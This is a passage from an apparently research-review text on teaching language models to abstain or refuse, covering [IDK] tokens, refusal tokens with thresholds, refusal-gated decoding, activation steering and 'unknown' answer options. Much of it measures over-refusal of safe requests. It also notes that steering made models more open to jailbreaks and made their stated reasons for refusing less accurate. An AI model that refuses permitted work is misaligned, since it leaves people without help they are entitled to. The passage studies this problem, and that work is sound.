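If [IDK] has a probability of 0.01, the loss is 2.51. Moving 0.09 of probability from "Germany" to [IDK] lowers the loss to 1.82, and moving the same amount to "France" lowers it to 2.25. The training therefore encourages both shifts, and the model can still learn the fact. Because [IDK]'s share of the target is capped at one half, it never exceeds the gold token's share.

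If the model's top choice is correct, u is 0 and the ordinary loss applies, with an added term against false [IDK]s:

−log(1 − P([IDK]))

This term adds 0.01 to the loss when [IDK] has a probability of 0.01, and 0.69 when it has a probability of 0.5. Without this term and the cap, the model learned to put most of the probability on [IDK] everywhere.

The factor u depends only on the ratio of two probabilities. A gold token at 0.02 behind a top token at 0.05 also gives u = 0.3, although the model is much less confident in its wrong choice. The method also applies to every token, including those that state no fact. If a model predicts "tea" after "She ordered a cup of" and the text continues with "coffee", it has made no factual error, but training still raises the probability of [IDK]. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the method to names and similar tokens.

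They trained Mistral-7B in this way on a billion tokens from The Pile, a public text collection, and tested it on facts phrased as incomplete sentences. The table shows the results on PopQA, one of five such tests. Precision is selective accuracy, recall is the share of all questions answered correctly, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall.

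| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Coverage | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 100% | 64.5 |
| Threshold on the first token's probability | 64.6 | 20.6 | 31.2 | 32% | 11.3 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 40.3 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 72% | 43.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.7 | 20.4 | 31.5 | 30% | 9.3 |
| [IDK]-tuning | 78.1 | 20.5 | 32.5 | 26% | 5.7 |

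[IDK]-tuning lowered the model's F1 score on PopQA because F1 has no separate penalty for errors. With an error penalty of λ = 1, the original model scores −29 points per 100 questions and the tuned model about 15. The tuned model scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.25. At λ = 4, answering still lowers its score slightly, because its precision of 78.1% is just below the 80% that Chow's rule requires.

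Semantic entropy needs no new token and no training. In the version tested, software samples several answers, groups them by meaning and answers only if the largest group contains more than half of them. Its F1 differed from that of [IDK]-tuning by only 0.3 to 1.7 points on all five tests. On PopQA it gave almost as many correct answers as [IDK]-tuning, but 9.3 wrong ones per 100 questions compared with 5.7, a larger difference than one would expect from the F1 scores. Requiring a larger majority would reduce its errors but also lose some correct answers. The main practical difference is in computation. Semantic entropy needs several answers to every question, while [IDK]-tuning needs a long training run but only one answer per question.

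Additional training on the same text doesn't explain the gain, because Mistral's PopQA accuracy stayed at 35.2% when Cohen and colleagues continued its training with the ordinary loss. But they applied all the competing methods to the original model, so the fair comparison, a confidence threshold on the tuned model, is missing. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that after [IDK]-tuning it was easier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer would be correct. Software may therefore be able to get some of the benefit without using the token.

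Recall collapsed in the two smallest models, which have 70 and 160 million parameters. The new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and the logarithm in the loss then produced enormous corrections. The models drifted towards giving every token the same probability, and at the worst point the 160-million-parameter model predicted nothing correctly. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a better starting value for the token would prevent this. Among the larger models, recall and F1 rose steadily with size.

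Training on a token can also change what a model writes in words. Among 200 incorrect outputs from the tuned Mistral, 16% contained an expression such as "unknown" or "mystery". Software that looks only for [IDK] would treat these outputs as answers.

### Before, after or instead of the answer

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related method, SEAL, which uses a token called [REJ]. According to *PRISM* (2026), SEAL's training also includes a term that discourages needless abstention. While the model writes, the software uses the probability of [REJ] at each step to penalize risky continuations, so the token helps choose between possible answers as well as withhold them.

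*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* places its [IDK] token after the answer. It uses the five attempts described above to give each training question a knowledge score between 0 and 1. If the model failed every time, the training text contains the correct answer followed by [IDK]. Questions with higher scores also count more in training, with a weight that rises from one sixth at a score of 0 to 1 at a score of 1.

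On HaluEval, this model flagged 11% of its correct answers, compared with 50% for R-Tuning with the same token. It also flagged fewer of its wrong answers, 56% compared with 90%. Its accuracy was 29.8%, close to the 31.0% of ordinary fine-tuning. On SelfAware, a test set unlike its training data, it flagged answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones (42% compared with 16%). The method reduces flags on correct answers, but it does not reliably teach the model to recognize unanswerable questions.

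The position of the token made a large difference. With [IDK] before the answer, the model flagged 27% of its correct HaluEval answers. Replacing the answer with [IDK] reduced the share of correct answers to 21.2%. The model can take its own answer into account when the token comes at the end, but not when it comes first.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, found the same for words. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 models judge whether each of their own answers was true and corrected the resulting probabilities on a small sample of checked answers. They converted each probability into a phrase, such as "highly unlikely", using a survey of how people understand such phrases. Models fine-tuned on answers with these phrases used them with good calibration, which was best when the phrase followed the answer.

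A drawback of putting the signal at the end is that the user sees the answer before the signal if the system displays text as the model writes it. The signal also does not withhold the answer by itself. The models of Chaudhry and colleagues always answer, and so does the model with [IDK] at the end, so the operator's software must hold the answer back and decide whether to show it.

### Confidence tokens for routing

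The software can also use the signal to pass a question to a stronger model. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, fine-tune a small model to end each answer with one of two new tokens, "confident" or "unconfident". The small model answers the training questions, and the researchers add "confident" to its correct answers and "unconfident" to its wrong ones, then train the model on the results. The loss leaves out the words of the wrong answers, so the model learns to mark them as doubtful without learning to produce them.

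In its main form, R-Tuning puts "I am unsure" after the correct answer, so the model is trained to express doubt about correct answers. The method of Chuang and colleagues instead trains the model on its own mistakes, the kind of answer it will later need to flag. This difference might explain some of the cases where a model flags answers needlessly after R-Tuning, although neither paper tests this.

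The probabilities of the two tokens give a confidence report:

confidence = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

If they are 0.06 and 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. If the confidence is below the operator's threshold, the software sends the question to the larger model, here Llama3-70B. The table shows what share of questions the smaller model, Llama3-8B, had to pass on for the system to match the larger model's accuracy.

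| Source of the confidence score | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tokens | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Probability of the answer, after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence stated in response to a prompt | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

On MMLU, the combined system was about twice as fast as the large model alone. Better calibration did not guarantee better routing. The fine-tuned answer probabilities had a lower Brier score on MMLU than the confidence tokens, 0.206 against 0.320. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. But the system had to send 90% of the questions to the large model when it used the answer probabilities, compared with 39% when it used the confidence tokens, because routing by a threshold depends only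 on the order of the scores.

The tokens still worked on new material, but less well. After training on OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, Llama3-8B had to pass on 70% of MMLU questions. Chuang and colleagues also removed the correct option from half of the questions in two multiple-choice tests and had the model abstain based on the same confidence scores. The tokens again beat the other methods, although the training had included no such questions.

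### Would words have worked as well?

No published study appears to train the same model on the same examples both to abstain in words and, separately, to abstain with a token. Cohen and colleagues include no model trained to abstain in words. Chuang and colleagues compare trained tokens with stated confidence obtained by prompting alone. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* gives R-Tuning the same token as its own method, so it compares two ways of choosing and weighting examples. The published gains therefore reflect each method as a whole, and nobody yet knows how much the token itself contributes.

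A model might need fewer examples to learn when to say "I don't know" than to learn when to use a new token, because the phrase already has a meaning for the model before abstention training starts. But the phrase also occurs in novels and conversations, where it has nothing to do with the model's knowledge, whereas only the developer's training determines how the model uses a reserved token.

Some verbal signals can be adjusted much as [IDK] can. Zhang and colleagues compute a confidence score partly from the probability of the word "sure", and an operator can set a threshold on that score. *ConfTuner* (2025) goes further and trains a model to write statements such as "Confidence: 80%" by adjusting the probabilities of a fixed set of confidence tokens. A phrase can serve much the same purpose as a reserved token, but only if its wording and position are fixed. Chaudhry and colleagues allowed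 free wording and needed a second language model to separate the phrase from the answer.

A direct test would train two models on the same split of questions, one with "I don't know" and the other with [IDK] in the same place in every text. It would have to compare them at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends for any comparison of abstention. The test set should include equal numbers of questions with and without an answer, as in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), to expose a model that declines everything. Giving the same prompt to a model without this training would show how much of the effect requires it.

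Without such a test, there is no good evidence that models learn one form better than the other, so an operator can choose based on what the software needs to do with the signal. There is stronger evidence about how to choose training examples. Several attempts per question give a more reliable picture of what the model knows than a single attempt, and placing the signal after the answer has so far worked better than placing it before.

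## Can an operator set how often a model declines?

How often a model declines depends largely on its training data, so an operator who wants a more cautious model may need another training run. Jain and colleagues designed refusal tokens so that operators could adjust the rate without retraining. The developer trains the model once, and each operator then chooses a threshold for declining. They call every kind of declining a refusal, so their [refuse] token covers both abstaining and refusing.

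### Training with [refuse] and [respond]

The developer starts with ordinary fine-tuning examples and puts a new token before each response: [refuse] if the response declines the request, and [respond] if it does not. After training, the model produces one of these tokens first and then writes text that usually matches it. The serving software chooses [refuse] whenever

P([refuse] | request) > T

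The operator sets the threshold T between 0 and 1, and a lower T makes the model decline more often. In the paper's illustration, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model produces [refuse], followed by a correction that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it produces [respond], followed by the answer that Orwell wrote it in 1952. Users must not be able to insert or suppress these tokens, because a user who placed [respond] before the response might get an answer the model should withhold.

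To test the method, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on general chat conversations and on CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline for various reasons. Its training data had about 10,000 examples of declining and about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble requests the model should decline but should be answered. The test set had 1,000 requests the model should decline and 379 it should answer. A larger model judged whether each response declined, and its judgments matched human labels on about 91% of a sample of 150. The table shows the results without any threshold.

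| CoCoNot training examples | Tokens | F1 | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining only | None | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| Declining only | [refuse] and [respond] | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| Declining and contrast | None | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Declining and contrast | [refuse] and [respond] | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| Declining and contrast | Five category tokens and [respond] | 0.935 | 11.6% |

F1 here combines precision and recall for declining, not for correct answers. It is lenient on this test, since a model that declined all 1,379 requests would score 0.84. The last column shows over-refusal more clearly.

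With contrast examples in the training data, the token reduced the number of wrongly declined requests from 69 to 50 out of 379. The contrast examples made a larger difference than the token, lowering the rate of wrongly declined requests from 31.8% to 18.2% in the model without the token. When the training data lacked these examples, the token did not reduce the rate. The token's effect also varied between models. On Llama-3.1 8B, it lowered the rate from 19.1% to 11.4%, but on Mistral v0.3 it raised the rate from 12.1% to 14.5%.

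### Separate thresholds for separate reasons

CoCoNot defines five categories of requests that a model should decline. Safety requests ask for something harmful. Humanizing requests treat the model as a person, for example by asking for its opinion on climate change. Incomplete requests lack necessary information, indeterminate requests have no definite answer, and unsupported requests need abilities that the model lacks, such as browsing the web.

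With one refusal token per category, the operator can apply a threshold to selected categories. If the most likely of the five refusal tokens belongs to a selected category and its probability exceeds T, the software produces that token. Otherwise, it produces whichever token is most likely overall. Suppose a user asks which European city is the best, and the model gives [respond] a probability of 0.70, the indeterminate token 0.18 and the incomplete token 0.07 (invented numbers). Without a threshold, the software produces [respond]. With T = 0.1 for indeterminate requests, it produces the indeterminate token, and the model declines.

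Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 for the two categories that their models declined least often, humanizing and indeterminate requests. For both, 0.1 gave the highest F1. They didn't need to generate or judge full responses, because the token comes first and a single forward pass (one run of the network over the request) shows which token the software would produce.

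| Tokens and threshold | F1 | Humanizing declined | Indeterminate declined | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Category tokens, T = 0.1 for these two | 0.946 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
| Single token, no threshold | 0.940 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| Single token, T = 0.1 | 0.938 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |

The two category thresholds added about one wrongly declined request among the 379, while the same threshold on a single token added 36. However, Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same requests they reported results on, which tends to make a method look better than it is. An operator should choose thresholds on a separate sample.

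In another test, the software added up the probabilities of the five refusal tokens and declined if the total exceeded 0.6. This single threshold gave the same F1 as separate thresholds, 0.946. The main advantage of separate thresholds is therefore that they let the operator choose which kinds of request the model declines more often.

Jain and colleagues suppressed one refusal token at a time to test whether the categories were independent. The model usually declined fewer requests in that token's category, with little effect on the others. The exception was humanizing requests, because many of them also fit another category. A request for stock recommendations, for instance, may also need real-time information that the model lacks. With the humanizing token suppressed, the model often produced a different refusal token and still declined.

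Suppressing every refusal token does not stop a model from declining in words. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, the single-token model refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts and 16.4% of the safe ones. With the refusal token switched off, it still refused 63.5% of the unsafe prompts and 5.6% of the safe ones. Switching off the token avoided 27 unjustified refusals but lost 54 justified ones.

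### What the probability means

Jain and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of the single-token model in three ways. The token-level error, which compares the predicted probability of [refuse] with how often the model produces it, was 0.12. The response-level error, which compares the predicted rate of declining with how often the responses decline, was 0.27. The third measure rescales the probabilities to the lowest and highest rates of declining that the model reaches, which lowers the error to 0.13.

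They then applied temperature scaling, which divides every token's score by a constant τ before the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

With τ = 2, the three errors fell to 0.11, 0.23 and 0.08. If [refuse] and [respond] hold nearly all the probability, this setting changes a probability of 0.9 to 0.75 and one of 0.1 to 0.25. The order of the requests stays the same, so an operator who moves the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 gets the same decisions. Temperature scaling makes the probability more informative but does not help the model choose what to decline.

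All three errors compare the model's probabilities with its own behavior, so they don't measure whether a request should have been declined. An operator needs that information to derive the threshold from a penalty. At λ = 4, Chow's rule is to decline when the probability that answering is a mistake exceeds 0.2. Setting T to 0.2 follows that rule only if about a fifth of the requests with a [refuse] probability of 0.2 should be declined. Checking this requires labeled requests, and an operator who has those can find a suitable threshold directly with a sweep.

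### Keeping the decision stable

Chat software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so a model can refuse a request one time and answer it the next. Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to each of the 1,379 CoCoNot requests. The model trained with the refusal token declined all five times or answered all five times on 87% of requests, compared with 81% for the model without the token.

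Raising the temperature makes the choice of each token more random. The setting divides the scores as temperature scaling does, but the software then samples every token of the response from the flatter probabilities. Operators use high temperatures to get more varied text, such as in creative writing. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested the effect on refusals in seven models, using 2,650 prompts from three safety test sets. They compared sampling with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. When a model refused a prompt under greedy decoding, it also refused in 91.9% of samples at a temperature of 2, on average. However, a user can ask again, and 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent response in ten that did not refuse.

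Refusal-gated decoding begins each response greedily and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. A response that begins with "I" could still become "I'm sorry", so the software keeps generating. As soon as the text no longer matches any opening, the software discards it and samples a new response from the original prompt at the high temperature. If the text keeps matching, the software finishes the greedy response and returns it. The check needs only a few tokens because refusals are so uniform. In one test set, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of the harmful prompts, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

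The method raised the average share of preserved refusals at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that produced a coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. For prompts the models did not refuse, the typical response took only 2% to 4% longer, whereas finishing a greedy response every time nearly doubled the time. At least 98.1% of these prompts still received an ordinary high-temperature response. Two methods that screen the prompt for harm preserved about as many refusals, but in one test set they switched up to 77% of non-refused prompts to greedy decoding, which removes the variety the operator wanted.

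Most of the remaining failures came from refusals with an unusual opening, such as a deflection. The software missed 20% of Qwen2.5's refusals and sampled a new response instead. About a fifth of those new responses did not refuse, so the model lost about 4% of its refusals overall. A variant also reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and skips the greedy opening when the likely outcome is clear. It adds at most 0.5% to the typical response time.

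Refusal-gated decoding preserves the model's greedy decisions, including its unjustified refusals, and gives the operator no way to make the model refuse more or less often. A refusal token could keep the decision to refuse consistent and also let the operator adjust how often the model refuses. The software could compare the probability of [refuse] with the threshold T before applying the high temperature, so that the same request always led to the same token. Howard and colleagues did not test this, and at a high temperature the text after [refuse] might still turn into an answer.

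### Retraining and system prompts

An operator whose model has no refusal token can adjust its verbal refusals in other ways. The table compares what they require.

| Method | What the operator changes | Access required | Cost of a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The mix of training examples | The model's weights | Another training run |
| System prompt | Written instructions | The prompt | A new round of tests |
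| Steering | The model's internal activations | The network while it runs | A search for the right strength, with tests |
| Refusal token | The threshold T | Next-token probabilities | One forward pass per test request, after the initial training |

Retraining a model on a different mix of examples can also change how it responds to requests the operator didn't mean to affect. Jain and colleagues used up to 2,000 examples to train a model to decline questions about events after its training data ended. The model then declined about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, compared with almost none before. Even 200 examples had a noticeable effect. Adding one contrast example for every example of declining prevented the increase.

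The stage of training matters too. When Jain and colleagues added about 2,000 such examples to supervised fine-tuning, the share of these questions that the model declined rose from 12% to 67%. The model declined only 22% when they instead added the examples to a later stage, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, varied the number of safety examples in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 48% of the safe prompts in XSTest after training on 256 examples that contained only a statement of refusal, but 16% after training on 2,048. The additional examples added little safety, because the model trained on 256 already complied with no more than 3% of harmful requests. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on refusals alone made models refuse harmful requests at very high rates but also refuse many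 benign ones. When Kim and Kim's model was trained on 256 to 1,024 examples that gave only the reason for refusing, it answered 71% to 75% of the safe prompts and complied with at most 6% of the harmful ones. Developers may therefore get better results by changing what the examples contain than by changing only their number.

Changing the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, is the easiest way to adjust how often it refuses, and often the only way available to customers who use a model through an API. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), changing only this prompt substantially raised or lowered the share of refusals. Telling the model to put safety before helpfulness increased over-refusal, but the model still did not refuse every request. Such instructions have no numerical scale, and writing a target rate into the prompt does not guarantee that the model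 will meet it.

The same paper makes the prompt's effect adjustable. The software runs the model on the user's request with and without an extreme safety instruction, then compares the two sets of next-token probabilities to find which tokens the instruction makes more likely. It adds or subtracts the difference to make refusals more or less likely. This gives the operator a numerical control but requires running the model on two prompts.

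### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. In the simplest version, researchers record the activations for prompts that the model refuses and for prompts that it answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction r. While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of r to the activations h:

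h′ = h + α × r

A positive α makes refusals more likely, and a negative α makes them less likely. The operator can change α without retraining the model. But steering, like a system prompt, does not give the software a signal when the model declines.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can target one kind of request. They computed 11 directions from different kinds of request, including all five CoCoNot categories, and tested them on 100 prompts the model should decline and 100 benign ones. The unsteered model handled half of each group correctly. In Gemma-2-9B, strong steering along any of the directions made the model decline 92% to 100% of the prompts it should decline and 93% to 100% of the benign ones, so its overall accuracy stayed close to 50%. The two rates also rose together at lower strengths, so the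 11 directions worked like a single control. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded. On requests from the same collection, the category tokens of Jain and colleagues came much closer to working as separate controls.

A larger model allowed more precise steering. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) reduced an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals on sensitive Chinese political topics from 92% to 24%. The model still refused 99% of prompts in a test of harmful requests. Its score on engineering questions fell from 77% to 68%, while most other scores changed little. Simpler ways of computing the steering direction left more political refusals or weakened the refusals of harmful requests.

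In two models with 4 billion parameters, the method also reduced political refusals, but refusals of harmful requests fell too, from 98% to 78% in one model and from 99% to 55% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal in similar ways, so steering cannot separate them. This may explain why their results differ from those of Joad and colleagues, who used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

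Even in the large model, making refusals more frequent was less precise than removing them. García-Ferrero and colleagues raised the refusal rate for questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts. When they raised it to 72%, the model also refused somewhat more general prompts, and when they pushed it towards 100%, the model refused most of them. They suggest steering only when the prompt concerns the chosen topic.

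How easily an operator can control refusals also depends on their type. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that one direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals of harmless questions, which the researchers produced by instructing the model to refuse everything. In one model, removing three or more directions began to make the text incoherent. Son and colleagues also found that steering changed refusal rates most in Llama models and least in Gemma models, so an operator cannot assume that a strength chosen for one model will suit another.

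Steering can change a model's explanation without changing its decision. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, gave Gemma-2-9B ten prompts about its hidden instructions while steering it with the direction for harmful requests. The model still refused most of them, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Asked for its safety guidelines, for example, the steered model replied that it could not provide information that might harm others. An operator who steers a model to refuse more may make its stated reasons less accurate.

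Studies differ on whether steering causes more refusals of acceptable prompts than prompting does. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), steering at its default strength raised the refusal rate on benign prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points, somewhat more than prompting did. In *Steering to Say No* (2026), which restricts vision-language models to chosen subjects, calibrated steering rarely caused refusals of permitted questions, while a prompt that assigned the model a role caused many in some subjects. Calibration may explain part of the difference, since *PatchBench* (2026) found that steering every prompt in the same way noticeably worsened responses to benign ones.

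Ordinary tests can easily miss some side effects of steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to reduce over-refusal. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, even when the researchers had built the steering direction to preserve justified refusals. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behavior affected others, across 67 behaviors in three models. Side effects were widespread, and the similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of them. The paper also offers a way to predict which behaviors will change, which could help an operator decide what to test.

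Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning text can also sustain a refusal. This makes such models harder to steer predictably.

Training with category tokens might make steering more selective. Khindkar and Povarova describe a 2026 follow-up to the work of Jain and colleagues, in which Alagharu and colleagues fine-tuned models with such tokens. The training produced separate internal directions for the categories, and the researchers used these directions to control several kinds of refusal. Precise control may therefore depend more on the labels in the training data than on whether the operator adjusts a token's probability or the model's activations.

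## Does offering an "unknown" option improve the decision to abstain?

An operator who can change only the prompt can still offer the model a way to abstain by adding "Unknown" to the possible answers, allowing the reply "I don't know", or stating the point penalty for an error. This may make the model abstain more often without making it abstain on the questions it would get wrong, so a fair test has to measure both how often it abstains and on which questions.

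### Guessing after every abstention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, let models answer or abstain, then asked for a best guess wherever a model had abstained. The guess shows whether the abstention avoided an error or withheld a correct answer. One number summarizes how well the model placed its abstentions:

J = share of errors withheld + share of correct answers given − 1

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. If it abstains on 30 of the 40 errors and on 6 of the 60 correct answers, J is 0.75 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.65. A model that abstains on half the questions at random gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. J also depends on how often the model abstains.

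The researchers used PopQA, where every question has an answer but many of the facts are obscure. They compared asking each question alone with also instructing the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Wrong, of answers given | Errors withheld | Correct answers given | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% | 0.04 |
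| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 70% | 33% | 47% | 84% | 0.31 |

Gemini chose when to abstain about as well as software could using the model's stated confidence. When software kept the most confident answers at nearly the same coverage, 33.0% were wrong, compared with 32.5% when Gemini chose for itself. But the instruction gave no control over how often models abstained. GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its correct answers, and Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

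Zong and colleagues then tried a longer prompt that asked for a confidence score, gave the points for each outcome and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini's coverage rose to 56% and its J to 0.44. Applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence gave a slightly higher J, 0.48, at the same coverage. The longer prompt did better than the threshold on the other two models.

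The announced scoring was 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds 0.7. Only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were correct. The prompt improved the model's choices, but it still answered too often under this scoring.

### An extra option on questions that have answers

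Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic questions from the FLD and FOLIO datasets. Each question asks whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises, and one of the two is always right. They then added "Unknown" as a third option. The table shows the average outcome per 100 questions.

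| Options | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, False | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0 |
| True, False, Unknown | 59.5 | 6.0 | 34.5 |

Ling and colleagues then removed the "unknown" option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. About 66% of the forced answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knew the answer to about 32% of these questions (2 × 0.66 − 1). The researchers conclude that much of the abstention is an artifact of the prompt.

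Their figures also show that the models chose which questions to decline better than chance. The models got 79% of all questions right but only 66% of the ones they had declined, so they tended to decline the harder ones. Selective accuracy rose from 79% to 91%, and J is about 0.38, similar to the values for the "I don't know" prompt on PopQA. With the option, the models gave up about 20 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 15 errors, which is worthwhile if the penalty λ is above roughly 1.4.

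Ling and colleagues call GPT-5.4-nano on FLD the clearest case. It chose "Unknown" on 69% of the questions, although it had answered 62% correctly without the option. But when it had to answer the questions it had declined, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so it withheld very little knowledge by abstaining.

The option's wording hardly mattered. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models seem to infer the odd option's purpose. Its position in the list also made little difference. Two thirds of the abstentions recurred in all three repetitions, so they were not random noise.

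On ordinary four-option questions, however, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. One possible reason for the difference is that "Unknown" is a real answer in this kind of logic problem. Both datasets also contain conclusions that the premises neither prove nor refute, and the models correctly chose "Unknown" for 85% of those. When the researchers asked models why they had abstained on true-or-false questions, at least 94.6% of the explanations cited the question rather than the model's own ability. Many of these abstentions may therefore be mistaken conclusions about the premises rather than admissions of ignorance.

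Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, tested small models on multiple-choice questions with "Cannot be determined" as an added option that is never right. Before any further training, SmolLM2-360M chose it on 93% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge. Adding the option lowered the model's accuracy by only 23 points, so roughly one abstention in four replaced a correct answer, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Although the questions could all be answered, abstaining withheld little beyond lucky guesses.

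Four other models were also tested on BBQ, a test of social bias with an "unknown" option. Its ambiguous questions give no basis for choosing between two people, so "unknown" is the right answer.

| Model | "Unknown" on ambiguous BBQ questions (always right) | "Cannot be determined" on ARC-Challenge (never right) | "Cannot be determined" on MMLU (never right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 19% | 59% | 43% |
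| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 6% | 6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 83% | 4% | 7% |

The two smaller models chose the "unknown" option more often when it was wrong than when it was right, while the two larger models did the opposite. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in subject and number of options. OLMo-2-1B's choices were also unstable. When Rath resampled its BBQ answers, 27% of its "unknown" choices became stereotyped answers, compared with 0.3% for Gemma-2-2B.

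### How the offer is worded

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. The models were told to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%, and on average the checkpoints abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. Even without any scoring rule, the added line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

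Other wordings gave very different rates at the same threshold. Two paraphrases of the rule led to 35% and 10% abstention, and a version with point penalties led to 24%. A line that allowed "I don't know" without giving a threshold led to 55%. An operator who uses the abstention rate to measure the model's uncertainty may therefore be measuring the effect of the wording instead.

An "unknown" option can work better when it gives a reason for abstaining. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small vision-language models to identify a marked object from four choices. With visibility at 7.8 meters, Qwen3-VL-2B identified 38% of the objects. It abstained on 85% of the questions when the extra option was that the image was too unclear to decide, but on 53% when the option was "I don't know". For Gemma-4-E2B,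 the two wordings made almost no difference. SmolVLM2-2.2B chose the "too unclear" option on 96% of the clear photographs, although it could identify 85% of the objects in them.

Four of the five models rarely chose the "unknown" option when asked whether the object belonged to a given category, with "Yes" and "No" as the other choices. In the same fog, they abstained on at most 10% of these questions, even though their accuracy was close to chance. In the thickest fog, they answered "No" to nearly everything. The logic questions showed the reverse pattern, in which models tended to choose the option on two-way questions but not on four-way ones, so the number of options alone does not predict whether a model will abstain.

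Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models choose a remaining option or output ABSTAIN. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0. They focused on questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present, so a lack of mathematical ability could not explain a wrong choice. The table shows how often models still chose a wrong option under different instructions.

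| Model | Points only | Told to abstain if uncertain | Told to abstain if no option is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

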